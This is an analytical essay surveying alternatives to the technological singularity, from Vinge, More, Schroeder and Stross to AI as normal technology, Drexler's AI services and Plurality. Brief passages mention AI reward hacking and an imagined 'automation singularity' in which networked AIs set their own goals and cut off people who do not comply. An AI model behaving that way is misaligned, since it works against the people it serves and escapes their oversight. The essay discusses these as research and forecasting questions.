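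In A Return to MADness, Vinge drops the assumption that the nuclear danger of the Cold War is over. The great powers return to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that neither side will attack because both would be destroyed, while environmental damage adds to the strain between them. Clever, well-funded military planners keep raising the amount of damage they consider acceptable. Then, in one "bad afternoon", most people die while technology is at its height. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he thought the effects of a full nuclear exchange were very uncertain. Growing arsenals would be the obvious sign of this future, particularly if governments also began planning to survive a nuclear war.

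The Golden Age is Vinge's optimistic scenario, and it requires people to become wiser without becoming more intelligent. In 2007, Vinge thought that people with hope, information and communication quickly start to behave more wisely than their elites, and that the internet encourages this, though his confidence in the internet is harder to share now. In this scenario, the population declines peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and medicine keeps old people young. People who might be alive in 500 years have a good reason to care what the world will be like then. Later generations can gently try different population sizes and see which they prefer. We would be in this future if living standards rose for several generations while the population fell for reasons other than war or famine.

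He feared that The Wheel of Time was much more plausible. In this scenario, no amount of planning can prevent every disaster, so civilisation falls or staggers, recovers, and falls again. Nobody knows how deep or long such cycles would be, but the worst could kill everyone. There is no useful early sign, because a first collapse looks the same whether or not a recovery will follow.

Vinge's answer to this ignorance was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Doctors can learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, but humanity has only one history to study. Settlements would protect the species and, over many centuries, provide more histories to compare. As a first step, he wanted governments to make launches at least ten times cheaper than in 2007, when he put the cost at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram.

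Progress in AI since then is hardly evidence for or against these three futures, because they depend on politics, human nature and luck. They contradict each other, but Vinge said elsewhere that this is natural for scenarios. Nuclear war differs from the Age of Failed Dreams because it could interrupt an intelligence explosion that was about to happen. Someone can therefore believe in the danger of nuclear war without doubting Good's argument.

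### Change in surges

Max More's *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009), a post on the blog Strategic Philosophy, sets out ten scenarios by combining five levels of change with two ways each could come about. More wants people to use technology to overcome human limits, so he did not object to radical change. But he thought the success of Kurzweil's version of the singularity had reduced most discussion to arguments for and against it.

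| Level of change | Without central direction | With central direction or force |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | U-Turn: people give up technology, perhaps from exhaustion | Hard Return: a global war or theocracy ends it |
| Stationary | Steady State: people keep what they have and develop nothing new | Full Stop: compulsion holds technology at a fixed level |
| Linear progress | Strolling | Marching |
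| Surge | Emergent Surge | Forced Surge |
| Singularity | Superintelligence arrives through scattered efforts | Superintelligence arrives under central control |

Some cells are much better than others. More himself found Steady State quite implausible, since everyone would have to choose to stop inventing. He considered western Europe between about 500 and 1000 very close to a Full Stop, but farmers there adopted the heavy plough and the water mill in those centuries, so it is a poor example.

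Max More was most interested in the difference between a surge and a singularity. In a surge, a technology grows exponentially for a time, slows down, and may later surge again. He drops the assumption that all the important technologies take off together and keep going. A breakthrough brings rapid gains, but slow adoption, organisational inertia, sunk costs, activist opposition or regulation can then slow these gains. He gives nuclear power in the United States as an example of the effect of regulation. Progress might also slow because nobody manages to build a superintelligent AI. He still expected far more change between 2010 and 2060 than in the fifty years before.

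In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More described a surge as one kind of singularity. Progress would keep accelerating but never come near an infinite rate, and people would become posthuman in stages. His best guess for the timing was the middle of this century. Kurzweil accepted this version, which he said was compatible with exponential growth. By 2009, however, More was treating the surge as a rival to the singularity.

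Kurzweil's reply includes a small model that helps show how the two ideas differ. Let *W* be knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power available at a given cost. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time, so the model doesn't produce runaway growth. Kurzweil turned to his historical data for that. In those data, the doubling time of computing power fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by 2002.

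The important quantity is *b*, the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing yields. Kurzweil holds it fixed. If discoveries become harder, so that *b* shrinks in inverse proportion to *W*, knowledge grows in a straight line, which is More's linear progress. If *b* grows in proportion to *W*, knowledge in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. A surge happens when *b* holds up for a while and then drops. More and Kurzweil in effect disagreed about how *b* will behave, and neither had measured it.

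More and Kurzweil also argued about history. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, once companies had reorganised their work. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the technological trends, and that progress flows around obstacles like a river around stones. These claims don't really conflict, because Kurzweil's trends track the price and performance of technology, while More was talking about how much companies gain from using it.

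A surge is hard to recognise while it is under way. Suppose a technology initially doubles every year but follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling 1,000 times its starting level. After five years it has grown 31-fold, compared with 32-fold under unlimited doubling. The slowdown is unmistakable only after ten years, when it has grown about 500-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The clearest sign of a surge would be doubling times that get steadily longer. One slowdown would not be conclusive, because Kurzweil also expects individual technologies to level off before the next one takes over.

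The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are as consistent with an early surge as with the approach to a singularity. They make one of More's possible brakes, the failure to build superintelligent AI, look less reliable than it did in 2009. His other brakes concern how people and institutions respond, so better test scores have little bearing on them.

### Schroeder's Rewilding

In July 2009, a month after More's post, Schroeder gave a talk at Google's headquarters with the title "The Rewilding: An Alternative to the Technological Singularity". Schroeder (2009), in *Back from Sci Foo*, says it went down fairly well with a tough crowd. A year later, Schroeder (2010), in *Rewilding Humanity*, announced a talk about being human in a world where neither transcendence nor apocalypse is a viable option. The fullest statement of the idea is in the guest post of August 2011 that also contains his argument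 about default futures. There, Schroeder makes four main claims:

- Intelligence is a description of how something behaves. To look for a further thing behind the behaviour is a mistake, and agency in that sense is an illusion.
- Computing doesn't differ from other physical activity, a view he takes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.
- Every mind has a body, and even the most abstract thought belongs to some strategy that evolved along with that body.
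- Our physical form ultimately determines our values, and values steer change while consciousness is only a passenger.

Schroeder concludes that no amount of intelligence can be the main driver of change. His definition, which Danaylov (2012) prints beside an interview in *Karl Schroeder*, gives examples of what would happen instead. A baseball player running back for a high ball reaches the right place without calculating its path, by keeping the ball behind his glove and his arm at a fixed angle to the horizon. Schroeder wants engineers to work in a similar way. A town near wetlands can let them clean its water instead of building a treatment plant, although people who need a nuclear power station still build one. As people learn what natural systems can do, they leave more of the work to those systems, until the line between artificial and natural fades and their surroundings become "wild"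 in the word's old sense of self-willed.

Prices are an obstacle to a Rewilding. According to Immoderate Stoic's *Karl Schroeder on "Rewilding"*, a summary of another of Schroeder's 2009 talks, a healthy water table filters water more efficiently than a filtration plant, but the economy has no good way to represent its value, so a town builds the plant and destroys the water table. A Rewilding therefore needs better accounting as well as better ecology. We could tell that one was under way if water companies and city planners regularly chose living systems over machinery because the living systems were cheaper on their books.

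That future is coherent and quite attractive, but the premises don't rule out a singularity. Good's loop requires a machine that designs a better machine, and a machine could do that even if intelligence is only a description of behaviour and the machine's agency is an illusion.

Schroeder's own idea of a "technological maximum" illustrates the problem. In this future, everyone has the same perfect model of physics and enough computing power to run something like natural selection on designs. This process eventually produces any machine that anyone wants, which leads to a stalemate. The idea fits the Rewilding because no great mind does the inventing. But people living in the years before the stalemate would see new inventions arrive extremely fast, and they might well call it a singularity.

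The claim about bodies has held up worst, because systems without bodies now pass law exams and solve olympiad problems. The baseball example shows that a player can catch a ball without doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a machine without a body can't calculate. Schroeder's defenders could reply that language models rely on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text. They may be right, but if secondhand experience is enough, a machine doesn't need a body of its own. Exam results are still poor evidence of whether such a machine could handle the physical world.

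*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues more carefully that machines lack values of their own. In a living thing, thinking and physical upkeep are inseparable, and the paper locates desire and value in the way it harnesses entropy, roughly physical disorder, to generate its own actions. A simulated agent has no motivation in this sense. The paper predicts that such agents will be prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

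Even if this is right, it counts against Schroeder's conclusion, because a machine that hacks its reward changes the world in a direction that nobody values, including its designers, so people's values would not have determined the outcome. A more modest version of his claim, that people's values largely determine which machines they try to build, is hard to deny. But it leaves an intelligence explosion possible as long as enough people want one.

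Schroeder told Danaylov that he thought a singularity was possible but not probable. He wanted the Rewilding only to give planners a second perspective, and it does that well. It doesn't rule out a singularity, though, since a city can restore its wetlands in the same year that a laboratory automates its research.

### Machines that only serve

Stross had written *Accelerando*, a novel about the singularity, and was tired of readers assuming he believed in it. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (June 2011), he argued against expecting superintelligent AI or mind uploading, and against the idea that we already live in a simulation. He admitted that he could not prove any of these impossible, but he thought it unwise to live as though any were coming in his lifetime.

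In his argument about AI, Stross assumed that superintelligence would come by way of a machine equivalent to a human, and he thought such a machine unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of human physiology and survived because it helped primates survive, a function that is of no use to a machine or its owner. Buyers want software that understands speech and takes hints. They don't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watches sport all day, so engineers will leave out independent motives. They also have an ethical reason to leave them out. Switching off a conscious program might be murder, and Stross thought governments might restrict the research for that reason.

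Stross borrowed a way around the ethical problem from Schroeder and used it in his novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage project their sense of self onto an outside object. An AI built on this pattern would locate its self in the person it serves and feel that person's needs as its own. Stross thought it would be extremely unlikely to attack its owner or make itself superintelligent. In this future, machines have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain" and become ever more attentive to the people they serve.

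This was a rather good description of the 2020s. Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who complained that, as far as he knew, no novelist had foreseen the world that would come before a singularity, where machines are perhaps 0.01 per cent intelligent and millions of people can talk to them at almost no cost. Stross didn't foresee the price or the scale, but he foresaw helpful machines that respond to what people want without being their equals.

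The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Stross's post was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson himself doubted self-improving AI, and Stross had just linked to a post in which Hanson explained why. But he complained that Stross had left out the important questions: when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will stay in one place or spread, and how fast the world economy will grow as a result. Hanson said most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that designers will make AI helpful and leave out human failings.

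Hanson is right, and the gap in Stross's argument is larger than Hanson suggests. Stross gives reasons to doubt that a machine would start Good's loop for its own purposes, but no reason to doubt that its owners would start it for theirs. A machine needs no ambition to take part. A company could ask an obedient machine to design a better obedient machine, then ask the new one to do the same.

A reader commenting on Stross's post made the simpler objection that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with its own motives tomorrow if they could. Another pointed out that Stross had considered only AI based on a human template. Stross agreed with this second reader that self-improvement is probably much harder than it sounds. But developers have since built capable systems without copying human physiology, so Stross's reason for thinking human-equivalent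 AI unlikely is now much weaker. His claim that machines can be useful without being conscious has held up much better.

A related argument that first appeared on Stross's blog has also held up poorly. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam wrote that very little work on strong AI was under way because nobody had much incentive to do it. By late 2025, Stross was complaining on the same blog about an AI bubble propping up the American technology sector and the world's stock markets.

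Stross (2025) was still sceptical of AI in *Barnum's Law of CEOs*, where he wrote that language models are "not intelligent" and only produce text with the shape of an answer. He cited a study in which software developers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when they had actually become 19 per cent slower. The study is good evidence that people misjudge how much such tools help them, but weak evidence about AI in general, because it covers one kind of work with the tools of one period. Stross's description of language models is also doubtful, because a model that only imitated the form of a proof would not reach gold-medal standard at an olympiad.

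The argument about uploading remains untested because nobody has uploaded a human mind. Stross expected the body to be harder to reproduce than the brain, and he predicted a religious war because a copied mind would call the immortal soul into question. His readers doubted there would be a war, pointing out that religions have already adapted to a great deal. Hanson accepted that more streamlined minds would eventually outcompete unmodified human ones, but noted that this doesn't settle whether uploads will arrive before powerful AI or how long they would dominate if they did.

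We would have to look at who decides what machines work on to find out whether we live in Stross's future. He predicted capable assistants that wait for instructions, but an intelligence explosion run by obedient machines would look the same at first. His future would become much more likely if AI systems took over most of the routine work of AI research and progress still didn't speed up, because people had to choose every problem and judge every result.

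## Can AI change society deeply without running away?

Many people who doubt the singularity still expect AI to change society a great deal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity, and a group of social scientists compares it to markets and bureaucracies. The engineer Eric Drexler pictured AI as a large collection of services, while Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang want technology to help many people cooperate. Unlike Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, these views don't require AI to stop improving, so a better model is not in itself evidence against them. A stronger challenge to them is the possibility that a few companies will automate AI research before most of society has changed its habits.

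### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that institutions will shape its effects. As the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they never called AI boring or unimportant. They describe what they see as the median outcome and don't give probabilities.

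Their argument depends on separating four stages of technical change. Narayanan's slide presentation, which shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
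| Application | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model that passes the bar exam does well at the first stage. But as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Suppose a model drafts 95 of 100 contract clauses correctly. It is very capable, but the firm doesn't know which five are wrong, so a lawyer still has to read all 100.

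Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades because a company needs experience on real roads to make its cars safer, but it can't put many cars on the road until they are fairly safe.

The third stage depends heavily on how consequential the task is. On his blog, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's plan to analyse highly consequential tasks separately. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a birthday speech, but a hospital needs evidence, trained staff and a legal basis before it lets a model help decide who gets an intensive care bed.

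Adaptation takes longest. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to turn the shafts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

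Narayanan's best example is radiology. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The profession is now on course to grow for decades, according to projections that Narayanan cites. He says no one seems to have explained this growth by identifying something radiologists do better than AI, and he suspects that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. This is only one profession, and projections can be wrong, but it shows that AI can match people at a task many years before it replaces them at work.

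The four stages don't tell us how long the whole process will take. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes their core claim as very weak, even "almost tautological" to many readers. It says that a long causal chain runs from better AI to social impact, and that people can intervene at many points along it. The claim that this process will take decades is much stronger, and needs evidence about how fast people are moving through the later stages.

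### Over a billion users, and a fifth of firms

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people alive. American businesses have changed more slowly. About 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, according to a US Census Bureau survey. If the share kept rising at that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of all firms in early 2031. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this is only a rough indication of pace.

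Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the first figure mostly measures deployment, meaning that a company has made a capability available. Diffusion depends on what people use it for and how much. Their guide gives examples of low use from 2025 and earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day. A majority of American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

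The guide is less convincing about ChatGPT's growth. It emphasizes that the service reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million, because the curious early adopters had already joined. But this slowdown did not lead to a plateau. The number of users kept doubling roughly once a year, reaching 1.2 billion by September 2026, though the counts may not all use the same definition of a user.

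Hours of use matter more for the economy than the number of users. Narayanan's slides report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI makes people about a quarter more productive while they use it. If that held, using AI for 20 per cent of work hours would raise productivity by about five points, even with no new users.

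These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and the measure is becoming less useful. Once an agent can work alone for several hours after a minute of instructions, the time a person spends using AI no longer reflects how much work AI does.

The guide also explains why adoption feels so fast. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer and a connection, and many practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them. They usually decide not to, but still feel swept along.

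Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people should not have become more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a disappointing reception, or become less sympathetic if a breakthrough came the next day. They are right, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. The best evidence against their view would be firms reorganising around AI within a few years, with productivity growth speeding up to match. The share of firms that use AI at all rose by four percentage points in eight months, which falls far short of that.

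### If the laboratories automate themselves first

The Census figures are a poor guide to what happens inside an AI company. A hospital that adopts AI has to train its staff, satisfy regulators and change its routines. A laboratory that uses its own model for research has to do much less, because its staff understand the model's faults, can check much of its work by running the code, and can switch to a new version within days. The laboratory is the model's inventor, manufacturer and first customer, so the slow stages nearly disappear.

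AI could run away before it diffuses widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the leading laboratories would begin automating large parts of their research and engineering that year. It also predicted that each laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. If these workers also speed up development of the next model, a laboratory could go through several generations of models while use among ordinary firms rises by only a few percentage points. The resulting systems might then spread faster too, because they could learn a company's procedures without the company having to reorganise first.

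Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned self-improvement. They replied in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the system.

That answer works better for some bottlenecks than others. A clever model doesn't repeal a law or shorten a five-year clinical trial to a week. But unreliability is a fault in the AI itself, and better research could fix it. Learning curves fall in between, since an assistant that can follow vague instructions is easier to learn to use.

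Suppose, for illustration, that the four stages take one, three, six and twenty years, or thirty in total. Automated research might cut the first two to almost nothing, but the other two would still take 26 years. If the new systems were also so easy to use that early adoption took one year and adaptation took five, the total would fall to about six. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore holds only if the later stages stay slow even when AI is far better. The history of electricity can't establish that, because AI might help people reorganize their work around it, which electric motors could not do.

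They also doubt that self-improvement is close. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 test, agents completed all the engineering on two unpublished research projects but made little progress on the research questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have become more careful about this over time. In the main text of the 2025 guide, they say their framework applies even if AI improves itself, but in a footnote they admit that self-improvement would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. He said he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. But for anyone who expects it by 2030, his condition limits the framework to the next few years.

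Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that the technology is normal. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* suggests that their view seems to allow for AI that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, which would not be normal in any ordinary sense. The criticism is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor half accept it in their guide, where they say that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

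### Preparing for shocks nobody predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, meaning preparing society to react well to effects that nobody can foresee. They think the social effects of AI are much harder to predict than its abilities. They cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote a description of 2026. They say he was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social impact, as he has acknowledged. Few people foresaw how many users would take up AI companions, while the widely expected wave of AI manipulation in elections had not arrived when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

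In practice, resilience means protecting institutions that help a society notice and correct mistakes, such as a free press. Narayanan also wants governments to encourage the diffusion of AI and to pay for things that become more useful as automation spreads, including training, open data and energy infrastructure. He warns officials against both adopting AI hastily and hindering its adoption with too much procedure.

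He therefore disagrees with people who want to keep the most powerful AI in a few trusted hands. He argues that such restrictions make society less resilient, because they concentrate power and make shocks more sudden. If weaker versions of a dangerous tool circulate early, banks and hospitals can learn to defend themselves while the attacks are still clumsy.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that society will face smaller shocks first and learn from them. A laboratory that automated its own research could make a very large advance in private, and the rest of the world would then face the result all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But someone could steal a model that its developer uses only internally, and a model with internet access could do damage outside the laboratory before its developer released it. Resilience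 would still help in these cases, but it can't replace controls inside the laboratory.

People can also support much of this policy without sharing the forecast. *AI is not normal technology* says that these policy conclusions may be correct because AI is *not* normal, since it would then be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the case against drastic intervention doesn't apply to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

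### Models as markets and bureaucracies

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in how fast AI spreads. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans ask what kind of thing AI is. They think it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare them to print, markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which let people use what other people know.

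Modern societies are too complicated for anyone to grasp in detail, so people rely on summaries. Someone who buys tin doesn't need to know about a flood at a mine or a new use for solder, because the price reflects both. National statistics and election results also compress millions of facts, and all these summaries are "lossy", meaning they permanently discard information. A large model compresses an enormous body of text and pictures in the same way, but it also lets people rearrange the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application is relying indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

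Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) extends the idea. It borrows an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades made a national market possible. They also let grain elevator owners mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to fight a system that looked purely technical.

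AI summaries create winners and losers too. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it tends to do worst in rare cases and for people who seldom appear in the data, often without warning. According to the essay, AI also may not simply give rulers more control. Senior Chinese officials judge their subordinates partly by local statistics, so the subordinates manipulate the statistics. If the senior officials switched to AI-written reports, the subordinates could manipulate the documents that the AI reads. And a government that punishes open dissent has little data for predicting protests.

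The authors believe that talk about superhuman AI has already led to bad decisions. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those posts anyway. This case fits Schroeder's warning about planning for a default future rather well, though we can't tell from one anecdote how common such thinking was.

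Believers in an intelligence explosion could accept nearly all of this. The comparison with markets explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't set a limit on what the model can do. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text", and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents. Developers have since relied increasingly on additional training that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as working code. This training can take a model beyond the text it started from, as the olympiad results suggest.

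A model without goals of its own could still run Good's loop, as Stross's serving machines could, and a model that writes code and runs experiments is much closer to designing its successor than a market is. Farrell and colleagues agree that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from one day having the abilities of an intelligent agent, but in 2025 they thought such systems were very far off, so the dispute is partly about timing. Their account of power will be useful either way, because even an intelligence explosion would begin inside companies that have owners, rivals and governments to deal with.

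### A singularity that ended in 1918

Fifteen years earlier, in a blog post titled *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) had argued for what he called a "semi-crank pet notion": the singularity has already happened, and it was the industrial revolution. In his view, it was over by the end of 1918 and had all the usual features: exponential growth in technology that even geniuses could not predict, a disorienting change in human life, the end of old limits of space and time, and an embrace of the union of people and machines.

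He also found the vast inhuman intelligences, or something close to them, in markets and bureaucracies. These process information, expand relentlessly and treat people "like straw dogs", although they are not intelligent in the way a person is. His comparison is an early version of the one in the *Science* paper.

The argument depends on what "singularity" means. The industrial revolution fits two of the three meanings Yudkowsky separated fairly well, because change accelerated and someone living in 1750 could not have foreseen 1918. It was not an intelligence explosion, because people still did the designing, even when they used machine tools to make better machine tools. So Shalizi gives a good historical example of an event horizon without superhuman minds, but no reason to think that Good's loop can't start.

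The dates are also rather loose. In *As Cosma Shalizi says the singularity*, the economic historian Brad DeLong describes one stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the pattern for what followed. In their 2026 Knight essay, Farrell and Shalizi say that the singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". Because the singularity is said both to have been over in 1918 and to be still going on in 2026, the idea is more of a perspective than a precise claim.

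The perspective is still useful. In a follow-up post, *These seeming anchorages are themselves but floating seaweed* (2010), Shalizi quotes the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who thought that once people could change their own needs and nature, they lost the fixed points they had used to judge how to live. Gellner called the resulting vertigo "justified and salutary". Shalizi adds that industrial knowledge greatly widened the range of possible societies, and that the best science fiction is about which of them we should want. On this view, a singularity opens more futures than it closes, whereas Vinge worried mainly that nobody could see past it.

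Someone who expects a second singularity can also cite this precedent. A person in 1700 who assumed that the slow growth of earlier centuries would continue would have been badly wrong about the next two, and assuming today that growth will continue at its industrial pace could be wrong in the same way. The first transition also took generations, partly because people had to do all the inventing, and machines that did AI research would remove that limit.

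The history gives less reason to fear that one leader would outrun everyone else. Britain industrialised first, but Germany and the United States had caught up by the early twentieth century. Britain ruled many other countries in the meantime, though, and the example is less reassuring for them.

### Services without a single mind

In 2019, Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model called comprehensive AI services in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In many singularity stories, the first superhuman AI is a single agent that has goals and rewrites its own code. Drexler thought people should look instead at how engineers develop AI.

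AI development consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, designing a network, training it and testing the result. Engineers can automate these one at a time, with separate systems that each do a limited job and then stop. Together, these systems, or services, produce better systems, including better tools for AI research, so AI helps to improve AI without any machine improving itself. The collection becomes "comprehensive" when it includes a service for developing new services. It can then do anything a general intelligence could do, on request, while no part of it needs long-term goals.

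Drexler is therefore much closer to Good than Narayanan and Kapoor are. He accepts that automated research could bring very fast progress, and rejects only the idea that it would end in one superhuman agent. The obedient AI services he describes could also run the loop of AI improving AI for their owners, a possibility Stross overlooked.

His model partly matched what came next. Developers mostly built large general-purpose models, not thousands of narrow ones. They sold access to them as a service that answers a request and waits for the next, much as he imagined. But they have also worked hard to turn those models into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks alone. They have an incentive to do so, as the essayist Gwern Branwen explained in 2016, because customers will pay for agents, which work faster than tools that wait for a person at each step.

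AI systems with limited abilities may also be unsafe in combination. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, considers a future of many AI agents that provide useful services. It warns of an "automation singularity", in which AIs that control large networks set their own goals and cut off anyone who doesn't comply, even though none of them is generally intelligent. Its best evidence is that office software often moves work from the service department to everyone else, so the department looks more productive while its users get less done. This is far less serious than human subjugation, but it shows how a set of systems can make people worse off even when each one does its own job.

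Drexler's model allows for a runaway laboratory, so the possibility of one is not an objection to it. A company with the best research services could pull far ahead of its rivals even if all its systems worked exactly as instructed. Drexler's services would make a rogue machine less likely, but they would not determine who controls the service that makes all the others.

### Plurality

Weyl, an economist, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, start from that question of control. When Tang joined the government in 2016, the job description was a short poem. It ends with a reminder, for whenever we hear that the singularity is near, that the plurality is here. Their book *Plurality* (2024), written with a large online community, argues that technology should help people cooperate across their differences. They don't want one superior mind, however benevolent, to make decisions for everyone.

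Taiwan has tried some of this. In 2015, it used a program called Polis to hold an online consultation about Uber. Participants voted on one another's short statements but couldn't reply to them, so they had much less reason to start a quarrel. The program grouped people who voted alike, then highlighted statements that did well in every group. People who disagreed about Uber agreed on points such as passenger insurance, and the government drew on these for its rules. The program only had to find where participants already agreed, so it didn't need to work out the right answer.

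Quadratic funding, which Weyl helped to devise, applies the same idea to money by rewarding broad support much more than large contributions. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a common fund pays the difference. A project gets $100 if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each. In practice, organisers scale the payments down to fit their budget, and they have to stop one person from posing as many.

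Plurality is mostly a proposal about what people should build, so fast AI progress can make it irrelevant but can't directly refute it. A public consultation takes weeks or months, and a laboratory doesn't need public approval to start its next training run. If automated research gave one company a large lead, the most important decisions might never reach a platform like Polis.

People and machines working together may also stop doing better than machines alone. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, a person working with a program could beat a program playing alone. The programs then improved so much that the person had little to add. Politics differs from chess because people have to live with the result and disagree about what counts as winning, so a stronger machine doesn't make their participation pointless. AI research is more like chess, at least where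 a test can show which of two designs is better.

*Self-Improving AI* (2025), whose title appears crossed out, proposes that people and AI cooperate on the research itself and improve together. It calls self-improvement without built-in guidance "fraught with danger for humankind". But it also expects AI to surpass people at every task in the long run, and says only that there is still time before that happens. On that view, cooperation is a way to use the remaining time. A laboratory that expects a rival to skip cooperation also has a strong reason to skip it.

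## Do the arguments for runaway growth hold up as a forecast?

People who expect runaway growth argue for it in two main ways. Some extend historical curves to predict a date, but the curves are poor evidence. Others reason from the feedback in Good's loop. This argument gives no date, but it doesn't rely on an interpretation of history, and it is much stronger. Still, it shows only that growth could run away. Whether growth would actually run away, and whether one laboratory could leave everyone else behind, depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Researchers have barely begun to estimate this.

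### A curve made of smaller curves

Most technologies follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and then a levelling off. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected Moore's law to level off by 2019, but saw it as one in a series of S-curves that together produce continuing exponential growth.

His best evidence was a chart of how much computing $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the improvement continued through every change. The pattern is real, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks progress must stop when the current kind of chip stops improving, but it doesn't show that a sixth technology will arrive on time.

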